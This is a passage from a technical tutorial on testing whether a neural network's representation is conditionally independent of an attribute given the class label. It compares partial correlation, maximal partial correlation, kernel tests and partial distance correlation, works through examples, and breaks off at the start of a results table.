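The one-hot argument is exact for the true class means, but we have to estimate them from the available images. If a class has a single image, its sample mean is that image, so both residuals are zero and the class contributes nothing. If it has two images, the residuals of each variable are equal and opposite, so the correlation within that class is +1 or −1 unless either variable is constant.

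Estimating k class means also uses k degrees of freedom. In Fisher's formula from the previous section, the number of conditioning variables is c = k − 1. Suppose 1,000 images fall into 500 classes of two. Under conditional independence, with Gaussian noise of equal variance in every class, the sample partial correlation has a standard deviation of about 0.045. Treating the residuals as 1,000 independent pairs would give 0.032 instead, and a test at the 5 per cent level would then have a type I error rate of about 17 per cent.

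Some common remedies for rare classes leave part of the label's effect in the residuals, although the adjustment was meant to remove it. Ridge regression stabilises estimates by shrinking coefficients towards zero. With a penalty of 5 and a class of five images, it removes only half of the gap between the class mean and the intercept. The other half stays in the residuals of both R and B and can make these residuals correlate. Merging several rare classes into one has a similar effect, because the differences between the original classes then stay in the residuals.

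He and colleagues instead set minimum sizes. They chose 100 pairs of attributes in a collection of face photographs, with one as the label and the other as the tested variable. They kept only the 85 pairs for which every test set had at least 100 images of each of the four combinations. Their chest radiographs include only 170 images that show a tube but no pneumothorax, or about 34 for each of five test sets.

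The argument does not apply to soft labels, which are probabilities, such as the share of annotators who called an animal a dog or the probability that another network assigned to "dog". A soft label can take any value between 0 and 1, so a short list of indicators can't represent it. Suppose the share p is spread evenly over that range, and R and B both have mean 4p(1 − p), which is highest for the most ambiguous animals. If each also has independent noise with standard deviation 0.3, R and B are conditionally independent given p. But their means are symmetric around p = 0.5, so linear regression on p has zero slope and the partial correlation is 0.50.

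Rounding p to a hard label of "dog" or "cat" and subtracting the class means also gives 0.50. That figure is correct for the rounded label, because R and B both still vary with how ambiguous the animal is, which makes them dependent within each rounded class. Conditional independence given p does not imply conditional independence given a coarser version of p, so binning any continuous covariate can leave the same kind of dependence.

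### When the label leaves no residual

If the label determines B, then B equals its class mean for every image, so $e_B$ is always zero. The partial correlation is then 0/0, which is undefined. On a computer, rounding errors can leave tiny residuals whose correlation is meaningless, so it helps to check how much of B's variance remains before interpreting the result.

Reimers and colleagues encountered this case with photographs of cats and dogs. They trained networks on sets with different proportions of dark dogs and light cats, and tested them on images in which colour did not predict species. When every training dog was light and every cat dark, an ordinary network classified 62.7 per cent of the test images correctly, and one with a penalty for dependence on fur colour given the label classified 61.5 per cent correctly. With the colours reversed, the ordinary network scored 61.2 per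 cent and the penalised one 61.6 per cent. In both cases there was no dependence for the penalty to remove, because colour did not vary within either class. When 10 per cent of the dogs were dark and 10 per cent of the cats light, even the ordinary network reached 80.0 per cent.

Their artificial images come close to the same situation. Every training image of a cross is green and every square is violet, so a variable that recorded only "green" or "violet" would leave no residual. They added random noise to the hue of each pixel and used the average colour of the noisy image as B, so the only variation left within each class is slight differences in shade. A test on such data shows whether R follows those slight differences. It doesn't directly show whether R also depends on the much larger difference between green and violet, though that is a plausible inference if the network processes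 colour smoothly.

R can also have no residual, for example when a perfect classifier outputs only the class name. The test then cannot show how the network arrived at its answers, and an inner layer may still vary within the class. In two of the tests by Reimers, Penzel and colleagues, the label explained all of the observed variance. They mark these results with a star but still record them as "not used". Recording such cases as untestable would be safer.

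More often B is constant in some classes and varies in others. For example, in the image archive that the same study used, coloured patches appear only next to benign skin lesions. The malignant images therefore have no variation in B and add nothing to the numerator, but their variation in R still increases the denominator. If the two classes are equally common and R has the same variance in both, a correlation of 0.5 among the benign images gives a partial correlation of 0.35.

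### Zero partial correlation with dependence in every class

Even with one-hot coding, a partial correlation of zero does not prove conditional independence. As in the previous section, linear correlation may miss dependence within a class, or covariances with opposite signs in different classes may cancel when averaged.

Suppose R and B have variance 1 in each of two equally common classes, with a correlation of +0.5 in one and −0.5 in the other. The average covariance is 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0, so the partial correlation is zero. With 100 images per class, a separate test in each class would almost certainly detect the dependence, but the pooled test would usually miss it no matter how many images we collected. He et al. use a different measure of dependence, which scores how well an attacker can infer B within each class. It is also a weighted average over classes, so they recommend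 looking at each class's score.

They also give a more extreme example, in which L and B are independent tosses of a fair coin, recorded as 0 or 1, and R is 1 if they differ and 0 if they agree. R equals B when L = 0 and 1 − B when L = 1, so L and R together determine B. The correlation between R and B is +1 in the first class and −1 in the second, but their raw correlation and their partial correlation given L are both zero. Transforming R and B individually does not help, because each takes only two values and any function of a two-valued variable is linear in it.

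## Maximal partial correlation and what a zero means

Suppose the unit that responds to both very dark and very bright fur has activation R = B², where B is the brightness of the fur. Suppose also that B is standard normal within each class, with 0 for a medium shade. The partial correlation between B and R given the label is zero, although B determines R. Correlating R with B² instead of B would give 1. With a real network we don't know in advance which transformation to use, so we can search over all of them and keep the largest correlation.

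### Maximal correlation

Without a label, this search gives the maximal correlation, also known as HGR after Hirschfeld, Gebelein and Rényi:

$$\rho_{\max}(R,B) = \sup_{f,g}\ \mathrm{Corr}\bigl(f(R),\,g(B)\bigr).$$

The functions f and g each return a single number, even if R is a vector with thousands of entries. Both f(R) and g(B) must have finite, nonzero variance. The result lies between 0 and 1, and it can't be negative because replacing f with −f reverses the sign of any correlation. *Fairness-Aware Learning for Continuous Attributes and Treatments* (Mary, Calauzènes and El Karoui, 2019) uses it to measure how strongly a prediction depends on a sensitive attribute, because most earlier work on fairness could handle only binary attributes.

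Maximal correlation is zero if and only if R and B are independent. If they are independent, so are f(R) and g(B), and every correlation is zero. For the converse, let f be 1 when R lies in some set A and 0 otherwise, and let g do the same for B and a set C. The covariance of f(R) and g(B) is then

$$P(R\in A,\,B\in C) - P(R\in A)\,P(B\in C).$$

If every pair of functions has zero correlation, this difference is zero for all sets A and C, which is the definition of independence.

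For two jointly Gaussian variables, the maximal correlation equals the absolute value of the ordinary correlation, so the search yields no larger value. *Testing Conditional Independence Using Maximal Nonlinear Conditional Correlation* (Huang, 2010) extends this known result to the partial correlation of jointly Gaussian variables.

For variables with finitely many values, Witsenhausen showed in 1975 how to find the maximum without a search. Divide each joint probability by the square root of the product of its marginals to get a matrix Q:

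$$Q(r,b) = \frac{P(R=r,\,B=b)}{\sqrt{P(R=r)\,P(B=b)}}.$$

The maximal correlation is the second largest singular value of Q. Singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches or shrinks certain perpendicular directions. Let $u(r) = f(r)\sqrt{P(R=r)}$ and $v(b) = g(b)\sqrt{P(B=b)}$, so that $E[f(R)g(B)] = u^\top Q v$. The largest singular value of Q is always 1, and the constant functions f = g = 1 attain it. Requiring f(R) and g(B) to have mean 0 and variance 1 makes u and v unit vectors perpendicular to the vectors given by those constant functions, so the largest value $u^\top Q v$ can take is the second singular value.

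The first cat-and-dog classifier makes a small example. Over all images, the output "dog" goes with bright fur in 37 per cent of cases and with dark fur in 13 per cent, the output "cat" has these two figures reversed, and every marginal is one half. Dividing by $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5}$ gives

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0.74 & 0.26 \\ 0.26 & 0.74 \end{pmatrix},$$

with singular values 0.74 + 0.26 = 1 and 0.74 − 0.26 = 0.48. The ordinary correlation was also 0.48. The two always agree in absolute value when both variables have two values, for the reason given in the previous section.

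Ordinary and maximal correlation can differ once a variable has three values. Suppose dark, medium and bright fur are equally common and coded −1, 0 and 1, and a unit is active for 90 per cent of dark animals, 10 per cent of medium ones and 90 per cent of bright ones. Its ordinary correlation with brightness is zero, but its maximal correlation is 0.78. A function g that gives dark and bright fur the same score and medium fur a different one achieves this maximum.

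### Searching with the label held fixed

Reimers and colleagues replace the correlation in this definition with the partial correlation given the label, which they use as a training penalty. The result is the maximal partial correlation:

$$\rho_{\max}(R,B\cdot L) = \sup_{f,g}\ \mathrm{PC}\bigl(f(R),\,g(B)\mid L\bigr).$$

For each candidate pair of functions f and g, one calculates f(R) and g(B) for every image, subtracts the class means from both, and correlates what is left. With a one-hot label, the within-class formula of the previous section applies to every pair, so conditional independence makes the maximal partial correlation zero. If R = B², the maximal partial correlation is 1, with f(R) = R and g(B) = B². It stays the same under any one-to-one transformation of R or B, because f and g can undo the transformation. Taking exponentials therefore has no effect on it, although doing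 so changed the ordinary partial correlation in an earlier example.

If R and B take finitely many values, any f(R) is a weighted sum of indicators for R's values, and any g(B) is a weighted sum of indicators for B's. The maximal partial correlation is then the first partial canonical correlation between the two sets of indicators given L, so we can again compute it with linear algebra instead of a search. With continuous representations, the set of functions has to be limited. Otherwise, in a sample where every image has its own value of R and of B, the search could find f and g that agree on every image, and the result would always be 1. Reimers and colleagues use neural networks for f and g.

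Subtracting the class means from R and B before searching for transformations can produce a correlation between the transformed residuals even when R and B are conditionally independent. Suppose R and B are independent and normal within each of two equally common classes, both with standard deviation 1 in one class and 3 in the other. Large residuals of either sign then tend to come from the second class for both variables, so the squared residuals have a correlation of 16/98, or about 0.16. Squaring R and B first and then subtracting the class means of R² and B² gives a correlation of zero.

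One-hot coding matters more here than before, because the search will find any nonlinear dependence on the class that the adjustment misses. Suppose three equally common classes are coded 0, 1 and 2, and R and B each determine the class. Then f and g can both return 1 for the middle class and 0 for the other two. A linear regression on the code removes none of their variation, as in the previous section's example, so the partial correlation computed this way is 1 even if R and B are conditionally independent. With one-hot coding, both residuals are zero, so the search excludes this pair of functions.

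### Transforming only the representation

Reimers and colleagues developed their measure from a simpler one by Adeli, Zhao and colleagues, in *Representation Learning with Statistical Independence to Mitigate Bias*, who transform R but leave B as it is. Leaving the label aside for a moment, they look for the largest $\mathrm{Corr}(f(R), B)$. Since f(R) has the same covariance with B as with E(B | R), the best choice is f(R) = E(B | R), the mean of B at each value of R, and the largest correlation is

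$$\sup_f \mathrm{Corr}\bigl(f(R),B\bigr) = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}\bigl(E(B\mid R)\bigr)}{\mathrm{Var}(B)}}.$$

Adeli and colleagues prove that the maximum over f alone is zero exactly when E(B | R) is the same for every value of R, a condition they call mean independence. The spread of B can still vary with R. In the example with R = B², an activation of 4 means that B is 2 or −2 with equal probability. The mean of B is 0 at every activation, so the maximum over f alone is zero even though the unit records exactly how far the fur is from a medium shade.

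For a variable with two values, such as sex coded 0 and 1, E(B | R) is the probability that B = 1. Mean independence is then the same as full independence, so transforming B as well would add nothing. The difference matters for variables like age, which take more than two values. Adeli and colleagues trained a network to tell brain scans of people with HIV from scans of healthy people while removing the effect of age. Their criterion would accept features that separate middle-aged patients from a mixture of young and old ones if both groups had the same average age. To guard against this, they also tracked distance correlation and mutual information, which are zero only under full independence.

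### What a zero means for a class label

Reimers and colleagues added a search over g to the criterion of Adeli and colleagues, so that a zero implies independence rather than only mean independence. They also added the label, but a zero is then a weaker condition than conditional independence, because partial correlation averages over the classes.

To see what a zero does imply, define the gap in class l as the difference between the joint distribution and the product of the marginals:

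$$\Delta_l(r,b) = P(R=r,B=b\mid L=l) - P(R=r\mid L=l)\,P(B=b\mid L=l).$$

Conditional independence means that every gap is zero in every class. The covariance of f(R) and g(B) within a class is a weighted sum of the gaps, $\sum_{r,b} f(r)\,g(b)\,\Delta_l(r,b)$. Xu and Zheng (2023), in *Neural Feature Learning in Function Space*, use the same idea for two variables without a label. They divide the gap by the product of the marginals and treat the result as a function. The covariance of f and g is then the inner product of that function with the product of f and g.

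Averaging over the classes gives the numerator of the partial correlation:

$$\sum_l p_l\,\mathrm{Cov}\bigl(f(R),g(B)\mid L=l\bigr) = \sum_{r,b} f(r)\,g(b)\Bigl[\sum_l p_l\,\Delta_l(r,b)\Bigr].$$

The maximal partial correlation is zero if and only if this expression is zero for all f and g. Choosing f and g to pick out a single value of R and a single value of B leaves just one term, so the bracket must be zero for every r and b. Written out, the condition is

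$$P(R=r,\,B=b) = \sum_l P(L=l)\,P(R=r\mid L=l)\,P(B=b\mid L=l).$$

The right-hand side describes what one would get by shuffling B among the images of each class and then discarding the labels. A zero therefore means that such shuffling leaves the pooled distribution of pairs (R, B) unchanged. Dividing both sides by P(R = r) gives another reading:

$$P(B=b\mid R=r) = \sum_l P(L=l\mid R=r)\,P(B=b\mid L=l).$$

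When the label is unknown, the best way to predict B from R is to use R to guess the class and then rely on how common each value of B is in each class. This is a meaningful property of a representation, but conditional independence also requires that R does not help predict B when the label is known.

The averaged condition can be called *weak conditional independence*. *Deep Nonparametric Conditional Independence Tests for Images* (2024) uses this term for a kernel test whose transformations of R do not depend on the conditioning variable, and credits the distinction between weak and strong versions to Li and Fan. *Transitional Conditional Independence* (2021) uses the same term for a very general definition of conditional independence, for spaces on which conditional distributions may not exist. *The Generalised Kernel Covariance Measure* (2026) instead uses "mean-zero" for tests that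 check only whether conditional covariances average to zero. It notes that these tests miss dependence that averages out, no matter how large the set of functions is.

### Dependence that cancels between classes

The gaps explain why transformations did not help with the two coins of the previous section, where R equals B in class 0 and 1 − B in class 1. If R and B were independent within a class, each combination of their values would have probability 0.25 in that class.

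| R | B | Gap in class 0 | Gap in class 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |

Every average is zero, so the maximal partial correlation is zero. Conditional mutual information, which Reimers and colleagues offer as an alternative penalty, does detect the dependence. It averages a quantity that is never negative, so values from different classes cannot cancel, and here it equals one bit, its largest possible value.

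This cancellation depends on R and B having only two values. If B is instead uniform between 0 and 1, with R = B in one class and R = 1 − B in the other, then R and B are always equally far from 0.5. Taking f and g to be the squared distance from 0.5 gives a partial correlation of 1. If R and B are jointly Gaussian in each class, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is +0.5 in one class and −0.5 in the other, then their squares are positively correlated in both classes and the maximal partial correlation is 0.25.

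More values help because the averaged gaps must then satisfy more equations to vanish. The gaps in each row and each column of a table add up to zero, so if R has m values and B has n, there are (m − 1)(n − 1) separate equations. That makes 81 equations when each has ten values, but only one when each has two, and it is the same equation that makes the ordinary partial correlation zero. The measure can therefore most easily be zero despite conditional dependence when R is a yes-or-no prediction and B is a yes-or-no property, which is common in audits of classifiers.

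Strobl, Visweswaran and Zhang (2017), in *Approximate Kernel-based Conditional Independence Tests for Fast Non-Parametric Causal Discovery*, judge that cancellation is rare in practice. They construct an example with two-valued variables in which one class has 20 per cent of the cases and the other 80 per cent. The correlation is 0.22 in the small class and −0.06 in the large one, and the two cancel exactly. They expect this to be uncommon because, once they had chosen all the other probabilities, only one value of the last one produced the cancellation. They add that a test which leaves the conditioning variable out of f is easier to calibrate, and that in their experiments it usually did as well as the full version or better. But when they measured power, the conditioning variable was noise unrelated to the other two, so the dependence was the same at each of its values and could not cancel.

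Their argument is reasonable for data that nobody has tuned, but weaker for a network trained with a penalty on the maximal partial correlation. Training adjusts such a network until the equations hold at least approximately, and cancellation is one way to satisfy them. Even without a penalty, partial cancellation can make the measure small and the test weak.

The gaps can cancel only if there is dependence in at least two classes. In the archive of skin lesions where coloured patches appear only next to benign lesions, the gaps among malignant lesions are zero because B doesn't vary there. If the average is zero, the gaps among benign lesions must be zero too, so weak conditional independence is the same as conditional independence in this archive.

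### Letting the transformation depend on the label

The remedy is to let f use the label as well as R. Daudin proved in 1980 that R and B are conditionally independent given L if and only if

$$E\bigl[f(R,L)\,g(B,L)\bigr] = 0$$

for all functions f and g that have finite variance and a mean of zero at every value of L. Strobl and colleagues list several equivalent conditions from the same work. In one of them, g depends on B alone and only f uses the label.

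For a class label, the proof fixes a class l and a value r, and defines f(R, L) as 1 if the image belongs to class l and has R = r, and 0 otherwise. Subtracting the class means leaves f at zero for every image outside class l, so its covariance with the indicator of B = b is $p_l\,\Delta_l(r,b)$. If all such covariances are zero, every gap is zero in every class. With a continuous conditioning variable, f has to single out a region rather than one value. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (2025) does this with a separate weight function. Under dependence, some conditional covariance is nonzero over part of the variable's range, and a suitable weight can pick out that part.

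The next table shows the results of five versions of the search on the two main examples. The fourth row follows from a result in *Embedding-Bias in Conditional Independence Testing* (2026), which works out what a zero means for different sets of functions.

| Correlated after adjustment for L | What a zero means | R = B², B normal | R = B or 1 − B, two-valued |
|---|---|---|---|
| R and B | Covariances within classes average to zero | 0 | 0 |
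| f(R) and B | The mean of B given R is what R's link with the label implies | 0 | 0 |
| f(R) and g(B) | Weak conditional independence | 1 | 0 |
| f(R, L) and B | Once L is known, R does not change the mean of B | 0 | 1 |
| f(R, L) and g(B) | Conditional independence | 1 | 1 |

The name "maximal partial correlation" is older than the measure of Reimers and colleagues. Huang attributes it to Romanovič, who let both f and g depend on the conditioning variable, so a zero in Romanovič's version does imply conditional independence. *Reframed GES with a Neural Conditional Dependence Measure* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) proves this for the square of the same quantity and uses neural networks for f and g. Readers who see a maximal partial correlation of zero should therefore check whether f and g could depend on the label.

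Huang's own measure, the maximal nonlinear conditional correlation at l, is the largest correlation of f(R) and g(B) among cases with L = l. It is never negative, and it is zero at every value of L if and only if R and B are conditionally independent. (If L is continuous, it may be nonzero on a set of values with total probability zero.) In the example with two coins, it is 1 in both classes. For jointly Gaussian variables, it equals the absolute partial correlation at every value of L. To get a single test statistic for a continuous L, Huang squares the estimates at several points and adds them up, weighted by the density of L, so they cannot cancel.

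For a class label, Romanovič's version equals the largest of Huang's values. Write $m_l$ for the maximal correlation within class l, and $s_l$ and $t_l$ for the standard deviations of f and g in that class. Then

$$\sum_l p_l\,\mathrm{Cov}(f,g\mid L=l) \;\le\; \sum_l p_l\,m_l\,s_l\,t_l \;\le\; \max_l m_l\,\sqrt{\sum_l p_l s_l^2\ \sum_l p_l t_l^2},$$

where the last step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Dividing by the square root shows that no pair can exceed the largest $m_l$. Functions that vary only within the most dependent class can reach it, or at least come arbitrarily close. Mary and colleagues arrive at the same number from the side of fairness. They require the maximal correlation between prediction and sensitive attribute to stay below a tolerance in every class, which limits the largest value.

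Romanovič's measure has to be interpreted differently from that of Reimers and colleagues. In an example adapted from Huang, a unit copies the brightness of the fur for dogs and is constant for cats, and brightness has the same distribution in both species. Huang's measure is 1 for dogs and 0 for cats, so Romanovič's is 1 however few dogs there are. The measure of Reimers and colleagues is the square root of the share of dogs, which is 0.71 if half the animals are dogs and 0.1 if only 1 per cent are. Their measure can therefore be small even when there is complete dependence in a rare class, and a large value of Romanovič's may be due to very few images.

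### When the representation reveals the label

The simpler search over f(R) and g(B) is enough when R determines the label exactly, so that L = h(R) for some function h. Any function f(R, L) can then be written as f(R, h(R)), which is a function of R alone. The search therefore includes every pair f(R, L) and g(B) in Daudin's condition, so a maximal partial correlation of zero implies conditional independence.

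The gaps lead to the same conclusion. If R determines the label, each value of R occurs in only one class, so the average gap at that value has at most one nonzero term and nothing can cancel it. The same argument applies if B determines the label, as it probably does in the artificial images of Reimers and colleagues, where the crosses are green and the squares violet.

The inner layers of an accurate classifier may nearly meet the condition, and meeting it approximately already helps. In the example with two coins, suppose we add a second unit that equals the class with probability q, whatever the value of B. Let f be the first unit's value when the second unit is 0, and one minus that value when the second unit is 1. Then f(R) equals B whenever the second unit is correct. For q of at least one half, the maximal partial correlation of the pair of units with B is 2q − 1, which is 0.8 if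 the second unit is correct 90 per cent of the time and 0.2 if it is correct 60 per cent of the time. No weighted sum of the two units has a nonzero partial correlation with B, so a search limited to linear functions would miss the dependence even if the second unit were always correct.

A single prediction often fails the condition. If a network gives some dogs and some cats a score of 0.7 for "dog", that score does not determine the species, and dependence on colour among the dogs can cancel dependence on colour among the cats. With more than two classes, even a network that always recognises dogs can fail the condition, because it may give both cats and horses a "dog" score near zero, which does not distinguish them. A perfect classifier that outputs only the class name meets the condition, but it leaves no residual to test.

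Testing an inner layer that determines the label avoids this problem. If that layer is conditionally independent of B, so is every prediction the network computes from it alone. But the layer must determine the label in the whole population of images. In a finite sample, almost any layer with continuous activations appears to determine the label, because no two images have exactly the same activations. If in doubt, one can supply the label to f as an additional input or run the search separately in each class, provided each class has enough images.

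## Kernel, distance and spectral measures

The maximal partial correlation is the largest partial correlation over pairs of functions f and g. With continuous data, the best pair has to be searched for, usually by training networks. An alternative that avoids this search is to fix a large family of functions in advance and add up the squared covariances of all pairs. The sum is zero only if every covariance is zero, and a kernel makes it computable even when the family is infinite.

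### Kernels and HSIC

A kernel k(r, r′) scores how similar two representations are. The Gaussian kernel, $\exp(-\lVert r-r'\rVert^2/2\sigma^2)$, is 1 for identical representations and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a speed set by the width σ. Every kernel is a sum of products of features, $k(r,r') = \sum_i \varphi_i(r)\varphi_i(r')$, and for the Gaussian kernel the list of features is infinite. If $\psi_j$ are the features of a kernel on B, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) is

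$$\mathrm{HSIC}(R,B) = \sum_{i,j} \mathrm{Cov}\bigl(\varphi_i(R),\,\psi_j(B)\bigr)^2.$$

With Gaussian kernels, the measure is zero if and only if R and B are independent. This is because Gaussian kernels are "characteristic", meaning two distributions with the same average kernel features must be the same distribution.

We can compute HSIC without calculating the kernel's features. For n images, we fill one n × n matrix with the kernel scores of all pairs of representations, and another with the scores of all pairs of values of B. We then centre each matrix so that its rows and columns average zero, which gives $\tilde K_R$ and $\tilde K_B$. The sample value of HSIC is $\mathrm{Tr}(\tilde K_R \tilde K_B)/n^2$, and both time and memory grow with n².

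The simplest kernel is 1 if two values are equal and 0 otherwise. Its features are the indicators of single values, so HSIC becomes the sum of the squared differences between the joint distribution and the product of the marginals. The earlier unit, which is active for 90 per cent of dark and bright animals but only 10 per cent of medium ones, has zero correlation with brightness but an HSIC of 0.095. This value is hard to judge because HSIC has no fixed scale and changes with the kernel.

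### Holding the label fixed

In 2004 Fukumizu and co-authors extended partial covariance to kernels. Let $\Sigma_{RB}$ be the (possibly infinite) table of covariances between the features of R and those of B. The conditional cross-covariance operator is

$$\Sigma_{RB\cdot L} = \Sigma_{RB} - \Sigma_{RL}\,\Sigma_{LL}^{-1}\,\Sigma_{LB}.$$

Zhang, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Kernel-based Conditional Independence Test and Application in Causal Discovery*, describe it as the partial covariance between all functions of R and all functions of B in the two kernels' families. For a class label with the equal-or-not kernel, the second term does what subtracting class means did before. Each entry of the table is then an average covariance within classes, and the sum of squares is

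$$\lVert\Sigma_{RB\cdot L}\rVert^2 = \sum_{i,j}\Bigl(\sum_l p_l\,\mathrm{Cov}\bigl(\varphi_i(R),\psi_j(B)\mid L=l\bigr)\Bigr)^2.$$

The measure averages over classes before squaring, so covariances of opposite sign cancel. With characteristic kernels, a value of zero therefore means weak conditional independence. In the example with two coins, the sum is zero.

To rule out cancellation, one pairs R with L by multiplying their kernels. The product kernel is zero for two images from different classes, and the sum becomes

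$$\lVert\Sigma_{(R,L)B\cdot L}\rVert^2 = \sum_l p_l^2\,\mathrm{HSIC}(R,B\mid L=l).$$

No term is negative, so a total of zero now means conditional independence, in line with Daudin's characterisation. For the two coins, HSIC is 0.25 in each class and the total is 0.125. But each class is weighted by its squared share of the images, so a class with 1 per cent of them has a weight of only 0.0001. A test based on this sum therefore has little chance of detecting dependence that exists only in a rare class.

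### The kernel test and its fast approximations

For some years nobody knew how the sample value of this operator's norm varies under conditional independence, so users had to shuffle the data among cases with similar values of L. Zhang and colleagues worked out the distribution for large samples. Their kernel conditional independence test, known as KCI or KCIT, pairs R with L. It first forms the matrix

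$$M = \varepsilon\,(\tilde K_L + \varepsilon I)^{-1},$$

where ε is a small positive number. Multiplying a feature's n values by M leaves the residuals of a ridge regression on functions of L. The statistic is

$$T = \tfrac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{Tr}\bigl(M\tilde K_{(R,L)}M\; M\tilde K_B M\bigr).$$

Under conditional independence, T behaves like a weighted sum of squared standard normal variables, with weights that one can estimate from the same matrices. The p-value comes from simulating this sum or from a gamma distribution with the same mean and variance.

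The test was designed for continuous variables, but it also works with a class label and the equal-or-not kernel. If every class has m images, the ridge regression leaves a fraction ε/(m + ε) of each class mean in the residuals. Zhang and colleagues use ε = 0.001 when L has one or two dimensions. With classes of five images, that value leaves 0.02 per cent of each class mean, compared with half for the penalty of 5 in an earlier example.

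The kernel test is more general than the ordinary partial correlation test, but when Zhang and colleagues simulated linear Gaussian data, it missed far more dependences at a similar type I error. On nonlinear data, the kernel test did better. They generated 100 random four-variable networks at each of several sample sizes from 100 to 700, and the PC algorithm recovered the correct structure most often when it used the kernel test.

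The other drawback is computing time, which grows with n³ because the method inverts and decomposes n × n matrices. Strobl and colleagues replace the infinite list of features with a few random ones of the form $\sqrt2\cos(w^\top r + c)$, where w is a random Gaussian vector and c a random number between 0 and 2π. Products of such features, averaged over many draws, reproduce the Gaussian kernel. By default, their tests use five features for R, five for B and 25 for L. They regress the first two sets on the third, calculate the 5 × 5 table of covariances between the residuals, and add up the squares of its entries.

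Of the two versions, RCIT (the randomized conditional independence test) applies the first set of cosines to both R and L and can therefore detect dependence that cancels across classes, whereas RCoT (the randomized conditional correlation test) applies them to R alone and misses such dependence. With a class label, k − 1 indicators can replace the 25 cosines, and RCoT then amounts to 25 ordinary partial covariances between transformations that require no search.

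On a laptop with 16 GB of memory, both tests handled a million cases in a little over six seconds, while the full kernel test ran out of memory at 5,000. The three tests had about the same power up to 2,000 cases, the largest size at which all of them could run. But each variable in those simulations was a single number. When a representation has a thousand units, each of five random cosines mixes all of them, so the tests could easily miss a dependence that involves only a few units. For a wide layer, it is therefore better to use more features and repeat the test with new random draws.

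### The share of B that the representation explains

A test statistic does not show how strong a dependence is. The kernel partial correlation coefficient does, by extending the squared partial correlation, a share of explained variance, to nonlinear dependence. Let $P_{B\mid L}$ be the distribution of B within a class and $P_{B\mid R,L}$ its distribution once R is known too. The coefficient is

$$\rho^2 = \frac{E\bigl[\mathrm{MMD}^2(P_{B\mid R,L},\,P_{B\mid L})\bigr]}{E\bigl[\mathrm{MMD}^2(\delta_B,\,P_{B\mid L})\bigr]}.$$

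MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, is the distance between the average kernel features of two distributions. $\delta_B$ is the distribution that puts all its weight on the observed value of B. The numerator measures how far knowing R shifts the prediction of B, and the denominator measures how far the prediction would shift if B were known exactly.

*Kernel Partial Correlation Coefficient* proves that, with a suitable kernel, the coefficient is 0 if and only if R and B are conditionally independent given L, and 1 if and only if R and L together determine B. It is therefore 1 for the two coins. For the second cat-and-dog classifier it is 0.064, which equals the square of the partial correlation (−0.25) because B has only two values and the dependence is equally strong in both classes.

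The coefficient is not symmetric. Suppose that within each class B is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and R = B². With the equal-or-not kernel, the coefficient for predicting B from R is 1/2, because R reveals when B is 0 but not the sign of the other values. The coefficient for predicting R from B is 1, because B determines R. The formula predicts B from R, which is the relevant direction for auditing what a representation contains.

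The estimator is simple and needs no regression. For a class label, it works like this:

1. Compare each image's value of B with that of another image from the same class, and average the kernel scores.
2. Do the same with the image in the same class whose representation is closest.
3. Subtract the first average from the second, and divide by the average score of each image with itself minus the first average.

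If R carries no information about B within classes, the nearest neighbour's value of B is no more similar to an image's own value than that of any other image in the class, and the result is close to zero. Computing time grows as n log n, only slightly faster than n. The rate of convergence depends on the number of dimensions in which the data actually vary, which helps with network layers because their thousands of units are often correlated. However, the choice of distance matters because a few units with very large activations can determine which image counts as nearest.

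### Partial distance correlation

Distance correlation also compares pairs of images, but it uses distances instead of similarities. It is the correlation between the entries of two centred matrices, one containing the distances between every two representations and the other the distances between every two values of B. Its population value is zero if and only if R and B are independent, whatever their dimensions.

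Székely and Rizzo (2013), in *Partial Distance Correlation with Methods for Dissimilarities*, add a conditioning variable. They define a space in which the inner product of two centred distance matrices is an unbiased estimate of the squared distance covariance:

$$\tilde A_R\cdot\tilde A_B = \frac{1}{n(n-3)}\sum_{i\neq j}(\tilde A_R)_{ij}\,(\tilde A_B)_{ij}.$$

In this space one can subtract from the matrix for R its projection on the matrix for L,

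$$\tilde A_R - \frac{\tilde A_R\cdot\tilde A_L}{\tilde A_L\cdot\tilde A_L}\,\tilde A_L,$$

and do the same for B. The partial distance correlation is the inner product of the two remainders divided by the product of their lengths. If $s_{RB}$ is the inner product of $\tilde A_R$ and $\tilde A_B$ divided by their lengths, and similarly for the other pairs, this equals

$$\frac{s_{RB}-s_{RL}\,s_{BL}}{\sqrt{(1-s_{RL}^2)(1-s_{BL}^2)}},$$

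which has the same form as the ordinary partial correlation.

Despite the resemblance, regression on a one-hot label removes every function of the label, whereas the projection in partial distance correlation removes only a multiple of one matrix, the distances between labels. Suppose three classes are equally common, and R and B are each 1 with probability 0.9 in the middle class and 0.1 in the other two, independently within each class. R and B are then conditionally independent, and their partial correlation given the one-hot label is zero. But the one-hot code puts every pair of different classes the same distance apart, while R and B separate only the middle class from the other two, so no multiple of the label distances reproduces their pattern. Here $s_{RB}$ is 0.375, $s_{RL}$ and $s_{BL}$ are both 0.433, and the partial distance correlation is still 0.23.

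A partial distance correlation of zero does not imply conditional independence either. For variables with two values, s is the squared correlation, so the sign is lost. Suppose half the animals are dogs, 70 per cent of dogs and 30 per cent of cats have bright fur, and a classifier answers "dog" at the same rates. Conditional independence would give output and colour a correlation of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If the true correlation is −0.16, s is the same and the partial distance correlation is zero, yet output and colour have a correlation of −0.38 within each class. The two coins also give zero, because the formula uses only pairs of variables and every pair is independent. Testing for zero partial distance correlation is therefore different from testing for conditional independence.

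### Comparing networks after removing another network

Zhen, Meng and colleagues, in *On the Versatile Uses of Partial Distance Correlation in Deep Learning*, use a second network in place of the label. R is the last feature layer of one image classifier, L is the same layer of another, and B is the correct class. A one-hot code would make a cat as different from a dog as from an aeroplane, so they represent each class by the language model BERT's vector for its name. Because the full distance matrices are too large, they calculate partial distance correlation on small batches of images and average the results.

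They applied this to networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using its validation images. The next table gives some of their results for ResNets, convolutional networks named after their number of layers, and for vision transformers (ViT), which process an image as a sequence of patches.

| Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 1 with class names | Network 2 with class names | Network 1, after removing network 2 | Network 2, after removing network 1 |
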